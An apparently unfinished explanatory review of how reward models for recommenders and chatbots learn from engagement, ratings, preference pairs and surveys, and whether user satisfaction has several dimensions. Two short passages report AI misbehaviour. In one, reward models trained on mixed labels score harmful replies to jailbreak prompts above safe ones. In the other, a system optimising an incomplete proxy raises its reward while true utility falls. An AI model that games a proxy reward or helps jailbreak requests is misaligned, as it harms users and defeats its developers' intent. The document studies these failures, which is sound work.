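# Representing several dimensions of user satisfaction in reward models for recommender and conversational systems

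## What is a reward model, and what feedback does it learn from?

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, products or films to show a person. Conversational systems, or chatbots, reply to what a person types. Developers improve both by training them on feedback, which requires a reward, a number that measures how good each recommendation or reply was. Nobody can score every output by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, on the feedback they have and use it to predict the score of everything else. The system that chooses the item or writes the reply is called the policy. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the policy or to rank its candidate outputs.

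Developers want the reward to track user satisfaction, which plausibly has several parts. For example, a film suggestion can suit the viewer well but take ten minutes of questions to reach. Satisfaction dimensions are separately measurable parts of how a user values an interaction, such as relevance, effort and trust. How much these dimensions affect the policy depends on the training pipeline and the kind of feedback it uses.

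### How a feed recommender ranks items

A feed recommender has far more items than it could score carefully, so it narrows them down in stages. On Instagram's Explore page, for example, a retrieval stage fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, an early ranking stage keeps 100 of them, and a late ranking stage puts those in order, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026).

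Retrieval has to use little compute. One common method trains two neural networks, one that turns the user into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each item (Meta, 2023). Training makes a user's list more similar to those of the items the user engaged with. The system can compute the item lists in advance and then look up the ones nearest to the user's. The late stage uses a model that needs more compute and predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions, such as liking the post, saving it, commenting, following its author, watching more than 95% of a video, or pressing "Not Interested".

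At that point each item has a list of probabilities, and sorting needs a single number. Meta's 2023 post gets there with a weighted sum, in which a, b and c are weights that the engineers choose:

score = a × P(click) + b × P(like) − c × P(see less) + …

In an invented example, the weights are 1, 5 and 20. Post X has probabilities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.01 and scores 0.30. Post Y has 0.20, 0.06 and 0.002 and scores 0.46, so it ranks first. If the engineers cut the weight on likes from 5 to 1 and drop the "see less" term, X wins by 0.34 to 0.26, even though the predictions are the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports no consensus on how to estimate the weights that best keep users in the long run. It adds that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds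 of further terms.

Most industrial recommenders still run in stages because they have to return results within strict time limits, as *OneTrans-V2* (2026) explains. A newer design trains a model similar to a language model to generate the identifier of the user's next item. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that such models commonly supply candidates to a later ranker. OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, can replace all the stages, and a ranker serves as its reward model. But in an online test that Chen and colleagues cite, showing OneRec's own top results raised time in the app by 0.01% over the existing system, while using a reward model to select among its 512 candidates raised it by 0.54%.

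### How developers train a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers usually train a chatbot. They start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated replies more likely and low-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It notes that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour, so chatbot developers face much the same weighting problem as Instagram's engineers.

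The mathematics is short. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define a reward model as a function r(x, y) that gives a real number to reply y for prompt x. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. The KL term keeps training from moving the policy too far in order to raise the reward. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(β × r) and rescales, so β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. If two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.5, the better-scored reply becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 148 times as likely with β = 10.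 A small error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in behaviour when β is large.

The reward model is usually a language model. In the older form, developers add a final layer that outputs one number; *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a scalar reward model. Newer generative reward models write out some reasoning before they give a verdict. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the generative kind did better on hard cases and worse on easy ones, and used orders of magnitude more computation. The reasoning may address several qualities of a reply, but the final output is typically still one choice or one score.

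### How choices become scores

Most reward models for chatbots learn from preference pairs: two replies to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a person preferred. The label contains no score, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

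Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all the pairs, where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together.

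The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every predicted choice the same. A model that has learned only from pairs can therefore rank two replies but can't tell whether either is good. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula at Kuaishou, with a user in place of the prompt and videos in place of replies.

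### Kinds of feedback

**Engagement signals** are records of what a user did, such as a click, a share, time watched or a return visit. They are by far the most plentiful kind of feedback because ordinary use produces them, but they don't record why the user acted. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. A user who never touched an item may never have seen it. Cunningham and colleagues note that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may be responding to the awards, the artist or the dress. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking Facebook users directly how well videos matched their interests. Measured against their answers, Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that more than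 half of the videos those rules marked as true interests were not.

Missing actions also cause problems in training. The datasets that Chen and colleagues studied recorded only one next item per user, so every other candidate counted as wrong in reinforcement learning, including items that users with similar histories often chose next.

**Binary ratings**, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, are deliberate judgements, but users rarely give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found a lower rate still in a Chinese consumer chatbot, where users pressed the dislike button 65 times in 40,000 sessions. The figures in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) show that 60%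 of video viewers used the reporting options on at most one in every thousand videos they saw. A binary rating also doesn't show how satisfied a user was, since a barely adequate answer and a superb one can both earn a thumbs-up. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that like and dislike labels don't explain why a user was satisfied either.

**Preference pairs** are common in training sets, but users rarely produce them in daily use. Wu and colleagues mention one reward model that learned from 20 million human-enhanced annotations. Hong and colleagues observe that real users typically see one reply at a time. Developers therefore have to collect comparisons from annotators or occasionally show a user two answers side by side. A pair forces a choice between two replies that might both have earned a thumbs-up, but the labels don't record the reason for the choice, and a single label doesn't show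 how strong the preference was.

**Satisfaction surveys** ask users about an item or conversation they have just experienced. Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The survey appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half the video. Li and colleagues report that the company shows it on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. Christakopoulou and colleagues (2020) measured a similar response rate at Google, roughly 2%.

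The same Google work, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, also found that users are more likely to respond to surveys when they are more satisfied, so the responses skew positive. However, platforms can show surveys to a random sample of views, whereas a small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments. A survey measures only what it asks about, and some detail in the answers can be lost before training. For example, Facebook's question about interests has a scale from 1 to 5, but Meta converts the answers to two categories before it fits its model.

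**Free text** is whatever users write in their own words, from a formal comment to an irritated follow-up. In the Google coding logs, an automatic classifier found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, which together is more than 13 times the coverage of thumbs ratings. Text can explain a user's reasons ("too long", "I've seen that one") better than the other kinds of feedback here, but a person or a program has to interpret it. When Nam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the classifier agreed with the human label 75% of the time. Satisfied users also tend to move on without commenting on the answer, and a correct reply can still annoy a user.

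### Scalar rewards and reward vectors

A scalar reward is a single number, while a reward vector is a list of scores, one per dimension, which the system keeps separate until a later step combines them. A scalarisation is any rule that turns this list into one number, such as Instagram's weighted sum. The inputs to Instagram's sum are predicted actions, and different actions don't necessarily measure different dimensions of satisfaction. Liking, saving and sharing a post may all reflect the same enjoyment, and they may not show whether the caption was true.

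In an invented example, a user asks a film assistant for a tense science-fiction film to watch tonight. Reply A asks several questions before recommending a famous film that fits the request exactly, and correctly warns that it costs extra to rent. Reply B immediately names a lesser-known film that fits more loosely, and wrongly says its reviews are excellent. Suppose that the user, after learning the facts, would score the replies from 1 to 5 as follows, where a high score for low effort means that the reply asked little of the user.

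| | Relevance | Low effort | Novelty | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Reply B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The two replies have reward vectors (5, 2, 2, 5) and (3, 5, 4, 2). On the night, the user would have pressed thumbs-up for either reply, so the log would record a 1 for both. A reward model trained on such entries has no basis for preferring an honest answer to a convenient one.

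### Dimensions, users and time

The table describes one user at one moment. A full reward could be written r_k(u, x, y, t), the score that user u gives reply y to prompt x on dimension k at time t. The standard reward model fits only r(x, y), which leaves out the dimension, the user and the time. Perhaps because all three are missing, discussions of "multidimensional" satisfaction often conflate them. They are separate problems, and fixing one does not necessarily help with the others.

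Different dimensions of satisfaction can conflict even within one person. The film viewer, for example, values honesty but dislikes answering questions.

Preferences also differ between users. Someone else might give the two replies the same scores and still prefer B, because quick answers matter more to them. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The Bradley–Terry formula makes differences between users easy to overlook, because a score gap of 1 fits equally well whether each person picks A 73% of the time or 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

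Judgements also change over time, even for one user and one dimension. The viewer who was pleased with reply B at eight o'clock may think less of it by the closing credits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar change across many users after YouTube began ranking "trashy" and tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months their viewing had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Platforms typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks, so in this case they would probably have seen only the loss.

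## Is user satisfaction one thing or several?

Keeping a separate score for each dimension makes sense only if people can tell the dimensions apart. Satisfaction has several causes, but that doesn't mean it has several parts. A wrong answer and a slow one can both annoy a user, and the annoyance may be much the same. If so, separate ratings for relevance, effort and trust would mostly repeat one overall rating.

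### Satisfaction as a weighted sum

One of the earliest frameworks for this problem came from spoken dialogue systems, which gave out train times or read email aloud over the telephone. Their developers could count correct answers, turns and misunderstandings, but had no principled way to trade one against another. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using satisfaction ratings to set the trade-off. Their formula is

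performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. Evaluators compare the facts that the user and system exchanged, such as the departure city, with the facts they were supposed to exchange. If P(A) is the share that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), which is 0 when facts match no more often than chance and 1 when they all match. Each c is a cost, such as the number of turns or of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

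The weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on come from linear regression. Developers collect dialogues, ask each user for a satisfaction rating, and choose the weights that predict those ratings with the smallest total squared error. They can then estimate satisfaction for new dialogues without asking users.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on 16 users and two timetable systems. Task success, measured by κ, gets a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. System A has the higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but it needs 27 repair utterances per dialogue and B needs about 10, so B has the higher overall score, 0.44 against −0.44. The formula omits the total number of utterances, partly because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs. Regression can therefore leave out a measure of something users mind if another measure is closely correlated with it.

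On real data, the weights depended a good deal on the sample. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, task success did not significantly predict satisfaction. Users presumably still cared about success, but they completed the task in 33 of 36 cases, so it hardly varied. For the train timetable system TOOT, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that speech recognition, task success and elapsed time contributed most, in that order. A regression weight reflects how much a factor varied in one set of dialogues as well as how much users care about it, which is a reason to be cautious about reusing such weights in a reward.

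*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) reports two experiments on a spoken weather service in which a hidden person did part of the system's work. In the first, with 76 users, the number of replies that no data were available had by far the largest weight in the formula for predicting satisfaction, −0.69. In the second, with 68 users and new dialogue software, the formula shared no predictors with the first one. After outliers were removed, the two formulas explained 58% and 26% of the variation in satisfaction. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that developers now use PARADISE much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

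PARADISE models user satisfaction as a single quantity with several causes. The survey that Hajdinjak and Mihelič used has eight questions, on matters such as pace, ease of understanding and whether the person would use the system again. Researchers usually add up the answers, but Hajdinjak and Mihelič report that the usability researchers Hone and Graham argued in 2000 that a sum is meaningful only if all the questions measure the same thing.

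Researchers can investigate whether user satisfaction is one thing or several with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Hone and Graham's 2000 questionnaire for speech systems suggested six groups, including accuracy, likeability, annoyance and speed. A researcher quoted in *Point, Counterpoint*, from the user experience professional association UXPA, arrives at four, one of which is verbosity. The number probably depends on which questions people are asked. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that most such scales were ad hoc and that few researchers validated them. Hone (2014), in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, still called for data to fully validate the 2000 questionnaire.

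### Six aspects of a conversation about films

The most direct test for recommendation is *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), which used 40 dialogues from ReDial, a collection of typed conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Five crowdworkers from a pool of 32 read each dialogue and scored three of the recommender's replies for relevance and interestingness. They then scored the whole dialogue on four more aspects, and finally gave an overall impression from 1 to 5.

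The results use R², the share of variation that a regression explains. An R² of 0.70 means that predicting the overall rating from the aspect score gives a total squared error 70% lower than guessing the average overall rating for every dialogue. The table also includes a larger study that the same researchers published a year later.

| Aspect | What the annotators judged | R², 2022 | R², 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
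| Interest arousal | Whether the system tries to interest the user in accepting an unfamiliar film | 0.696 | 0.365 |
| Task completion | Whether the user finally accepts a suggestion | 0.686 | 0.413 |
| Understanding | Whether the system understands and fulfils the request | 0.629 | 0.353 |
| Relevance | Whether a reply fits the previous turn and the user's interest | 0.568 | 0.186 |
| Efficiency | Whether a suitable suggestion comes within three exchanges | 0.325 | 0.160 |
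| Interestingness | Whether a reply mixes chit-chat with facts | 0.258 | 0.036 |
| The four whole-dialogue aspects | All but relevance and interestingness | 0.825 | 0.559 |
| All six | The 2023 figure also uses overall ratings of single replies | 0.844 | 0.607 |

In the 2022 study, the best single aspect, interest arousal, explains 0.696 of the variation in overall ratings (R²). Adding the other three whole-dialogue aspects raises this to 0.825, which cuts the unexplained variation by about two-fifths. A little of that gain is automatic, because adding a predictor never lowers R², but with 40 dialogues three useless predictors would typically add only about 0.02. Adding relevance and interestingness as well raises R² to 0.844. Siro and colleagues conclude that a single overall rating misses detail that the aspects capture.

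The annotators judged more than half of the dialogues inefficient, yet 64% of the inefficient ones still counted as satisfactory. Their comments suggest that some forgave extra turns as long as the user got a good film in the end. Others complained about repetition or about a recommender who offered personal opinions.

Agreement between annotators on the overall impression was only fair, with a kappa of 0.412. This version of kappa compares ratings from several people, and again 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eight of the 40 dialogues drew such mixed ratings that Siro and colleagues classed them as "subjective". Part of the disagreement may reflect different priorities, since relevance mattered most to some annotators and interestingness to others. This is the difference between users discussed in the previous section, and it would exist even if each person had only one kind of satisfaction.

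The follow-up, *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2023), covered 200 dialogues, including the original 40, with 70 annotators. Every R² fell. Task completion was now the best single predictor, at 0.413, and the four whole-dialogue aspects together reached 0.559. The larger sample is probably more reliable, and it leaves about 40% of the variance in the overall rating unexplained even with everything included. But the study instructed annotators to base the overall score on their aspect ratings, so the procedure created some of the correlation.

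Siro and colleagues also tried to predict which dialogues were unsatisfactory. The best model using all the aspects had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the best model using only overall ratings of single replies. F1 combines the share of unsatisfactory dialogues a model catches with the share of the dialogues it flags that really are unsatisfactory. The gap is not clear evidence for separate aspects, because the published rates fit a test set with just nine unsatisfactory dialogues, of which one model caught six and the other five.

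### Users and onlookers

In both Siro studies, the annotators read other people's conversations and had to infer satisfaction from remarks such as "I like it, I will watch it tonight". *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this kind of inference works. Over 45 days, 51 people at a university brought their own questions to a chat service, where 25 others acted as the search system and looked up the answers. The users rated each conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three outside annotators then rated conversations from the same collection, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

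Outside annotators and users gave the same grade in only 33% of conversations. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised agreement to 62%. When two annotators agreed and the third differed, the user's grade matched the third annotator's in about a third of cases. A majority vote among outside annotators is therefore an unreliable substitute for the user's own grade.

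Chu and colleagues also had the annotators reconsider their ratings, first alone and then after seeing each other's grades. Agreement among the annotators, measured by kappa, rose from −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.40, but exact matches with the user's rating rose only from 33% to 36%. Annotators can evidently converge on a shared standard without getting much closer to what the user felt.

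For 33 conversations the two sides differed by at least two grades, and Chu and colleagues looked for the reasons. The user was the harsher judge in 29 of them and gave a reason in 21:

| Reason for the user's low rating | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reply too short to be useful | 8 |
| Reply too long | 3 |
| Reply barely relevant | 2 |
| Reply one-sided or subjective | 2 |
| Slow response | 2 |
| Aggressive tone | 1 |
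| Outdated information | 1 |
| Disorganised presentation | 1 |
| No clarifying question | 1 |

More than half of the explained complaints concern length, and only two concern relevance. We can't infer from the list how common each complaint is in general, because it covers only cases where the onlookers saw no serious problem. Irrelevant answers are easy to spot, so the list would rarely include them. The list does suggest that users respond to qualities that onlookers tend to miss. But different causes of dissatisfaction may not be separate dimensions of it, since a user who disliked a curt reply might have given it low scores on every survey question.

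### The case for a single impression

Nearly all of these numbers are compatible with the view that satisfaction is basically one thing. In the 2022 study, interest arousal alone explained 70% of the variation in the overall rating. The four whole-dialogue aspects also overlap heavily. Their separate R² values add up to 2.34, but if the aspects were independent, the sum would equal their combined R², which cannot exceed 1.

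Nor does the rise from 0.696 to 0.825 show that there are several dimensions. Four cheap thermometers predict the temperature better than one does, because their errors partly cancel, and there is still only one temperature. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose a general impression accounts for a share g of the variation in overall ratings, and each aspect score is that same impression plus its own unrelated error. An aspect that explains R² on its own then owes a share q = R²/g of its variation to the impression, and several aspects together explain

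g × S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of q / (1 − q) over the aspects.

Setting g to 0.92 gives 0.826 for the four whole-dialogue aspects, close to the reported 0.825. With the same g, the formula gives 0.842 for all six aspects, and Siro and colleagues report 0.844. The fit is worse for relevance and interestingness together, where the formula gives 0.61 and the reported value is 0.583. A model with no separate dimensions therefore comes very close to the main results, though this doesn't prove that the model is right. We can't tell from R² values of this kind whether satisfaction is one thing or several.

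One possible source of the overlap is a halo effect, in which a single impression affects every score a person gives. Hajdinjak and Mihelič report a result that looks like one. In their first experiment, the number of "no data" replies was the most significant predictor of five separate ratings, including how easy the system was to understand. Missing weather data should have little effect on that. Users who didn't get their forecast may have given the system lower scores in general, although some may also have read the question about ease of understanding more broadly than its designers intended.

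General leniency can have a similar effect. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers worked with a simulated assistant and then answered survey questions from PARADISE on a five-point scale. The harshest gave an average score of 1.5 and the most generous 4.9. If some people score everything high and others low, the answers to all the questions will correlate even if nobody has confused one question with another.

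The way the aspects are defined also affects how much they overlap. In the 2022 study, task completion means that the user accepts a suggestion, interest arousal means trying to get the user to accept an unfamiliar one, and efficiency means making a suitable one early. A single reply of "great, I'll watch that" could raise all three scores. Some of the overlap may be real, since a recommender who understands the request is more likely to suggest something the user wants.

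Some researchers deliberately choose a single score. Manzoor, Cai and Jannach (2023), in *Factors Influencing the Perceived Meaningfulness of System Responses in Conversational Recommendation*, asked 90 people to rate replies from two film recommenders on a five-point scale of "meaningfulness", which covers the quality of the recommendation, its appropriateness and its coherence. Scores were higher for replies that mentioned more films or related items, and when the raters knew more about films. A single scale is quick to use and lets raters weigh these qualities as they like, but a developer can't tell from a low score whether the recommendation was poor or the reply was incoherent.

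Some evidence counts against the view that satisfaction is a single impression. The programmers gave the assistant about 4 for understanding them and about 2.8 for pace, so they were not just repeating one overall judgment. Siro and colleagues' annotators could rate a dialogue as inefficient but still satisfactory, and in the 2023 study relevance and interestingness correlated at only 0.40. Efficiency and interestingness seem to be the most distinct of the six aspects, but they also explain the least about the overall rating. Someone who only wants to predict that rating could drop them with little loss of accuracy, but anyone who cares about users' time has reason to measure efficiency separately, because the overall rating reflects it so weakly.

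User satisfaction seems most likely to consist of one large shared impression and some smaller separate parts, but it is much less clear how small those parts are.

### How to tell the two apart

More factor analysis of the same kind of data won't help much to distinguish a halo effect from a real tendency for good qualities to occur together, because both produce the same correlations. Three other designs would be more informative.

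One way to test for a halo effect is to have some annotators rate only relevance, others only efficiency, and others only their overall impression of the same dialogues. One annotator's overall impression then can't influence another's ratings, so a sharp fall in the correlations would point to a halo effect. Chu and colleagues provide a hint of what might happen. They used ratings of single turns to predict which of two conversations a user had preferred. Predictions from the user's own turn ratings were right about 86% of the time, and those from onlookers' ratings about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But onlookers also know less about what the user wanted, which could explain part of the gap. Chu and colleagues add that rating the turns first probably led users to refer back to those ratings when they judged the whole conversation.

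An experiment could also change one quality and hold the rest fixed. For example, a film assistant could give every user the same recommendations in the same words but make half the users wait ten seconds longer for each reply. If only the rating for pace falls, users can separate pace from relevance. If the rating for relevance also falls, the ratings show a halo effect, and a reward model trained on those relevance ratings would be learning partly about speed.

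Researchers could check whether the aspects predict different later outcomes, such as whether the user finishes the film or comes back to the assistant. If the aspect scores predict nothing beyond what the overall rating does, a reward vector built from them would have little practical value, even if the questions seem distinct.

All three would work best with ratings from the users themselves, which Siro and colleagues also recommend for future work. An annotator reading a plain transcript can't see how long the user waited for each reply, and can only guess whether a long answer felt thorough or tiring.

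## What is lost when satisfaction is reduced to one number?

If satisfaction is mostly one shared impression, a single number probably loses little as a summary of past ratings. It can lose more as a reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that were rare or absent when users gave their feedback. Those outputs can have one quality without another, even if the two always occurred together in the old data.

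There are four main arguments that something important is lost. They rest on different assumptions, and some are complaints about the feedback rather than the number of scores.

### How much one label records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average amount per label is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

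where p is the share of labels that are positive. H is 1 when p is one half, and about 0.47 when 90% of the labels are positive. By comparison, the film assistant's reward vector had four scores from 1 to 5. That allows 625 combinations, or about 9.3 bits if all of them are equally likely. Real scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a single label still leaves out most of it. In particular, it doesn't show which dimension caused it.

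More labels can recover some of the information lost in a single rating. PARADISE could separate the effects of task success and repairs with one rating per dialogue because the two varied separately across many dialogues. The method fails when two qualities vary together. Suppose every long reply in the logs was accurate and every short one was wrong. A reward model that favours length then fits the labels as well as one that favours accuracy, and more labels of the same kind will not separate them. But the policy can write long, wrong replies, which the length-based model would score highly.

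A survey question about accuracy would solve this problem, even if the developer then merged the answers into one score. The problem lies in the feedback, so it isn't by itself a reason to keep the output as a vector.

### One score for people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the quality the annotator had in mind when comparing two replies. Differences between users therefore have the same mathematical form as differences between dimensions.

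Their main theorem shows that the scores a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data rank options by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of options equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for an option must equal the actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering the option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average.

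For example, suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reply B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reply C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' preferences gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

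Reply C decides the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If a language model generates the candidates, B wins whenever C makes up more than a fifth of them. Halpern and colleagues discuss this kind of weakness. Paraphrases of one answer can change how the others rank, so the outcome depends partly on how the developer sampled replies. They also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. It ranks options by how many head-to-head contests each one wins. Here, it puts A first.

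Annotators can exploit the Borda count too. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so their favourite, A, wins.

It is less clear that B is the wrong choice. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% put A last. Whether B is better on average depends on how strongly people feel, and rankings don't record that. Here are two invented sets of values that produce the same rankings:

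| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| **Case 1: average** | **6.0** | **9.4** | **3.6** |
| Case 2: the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: the 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Case 2: average** | **9.2** | **4.6** | **3.6** |

B is best on average in the first case and A in the second. Every comparison comes out the same way in both, so no method that uses only comparisons can be right both times. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to recover the ranking by average utility. They also show that the learned ranking can differ from that ranking even when the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average, as in the second case.

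If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the minority loses information it needs to pay for college.

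They also tested the theory on a dataset in which the hidden context was which of two dimensions raters had used to choose a reply. Raters had picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

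| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the paper's proposed remedy, which predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of one number. In the simpler of its two versions, each reply has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

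P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that people disagreed about the reply, or judged it by different criteria. The share of variation in scores that the replies themselves account for was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both, so the method detected the mixture without being told about it.

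Predicting a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when each reply was scored at the first percentile of its distribution, which penalises replies that are excellent by one standard and terrible by another. This is fairly good evidence that merging two dimensions can hide a conflict between them. But the researchers knew which standard each label reflected, and they note that a developer who knew this could train two separate models and combine them explicitly.

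### Qualities the reward leaves out

Some qualities are missing from the reward because they are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it becomes harmful to optimise a reward that omits part of what people value.

In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives the system a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system optimises it as far as it can.

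Their theorem has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If both conditions hold, optimising any continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough for that level. The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. It holds, for instance, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and further gains in an attribute add less and less utility per unit of resources.

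Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The system starts from a chronological or random feed with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

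| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it began. A team that stopped checking at the midpoint would conclude that the proxy worked well.

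The loss in this example is limited. Squares are never negative, so pushing diversity below zero would free no resources for revenue. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep falling and keep freeing resources, and it is debatable how many real attributes are like that. Adding well-being to the proxy would raise the final true utility to 17.3, which is above the start but below the best possible 20.

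Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system could hold the unmeasured attributes constant, although this is hard for qualities nobody has listed. Or people could keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. Such revision guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. The KL term in chatbot training may also delay the harm, but it doesn't specifically protect the omitted qualities.

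If a reward vector has ten scores and none of them measures well-being, the theorem applies to it just as it does to a single score.

### Choices that users regret

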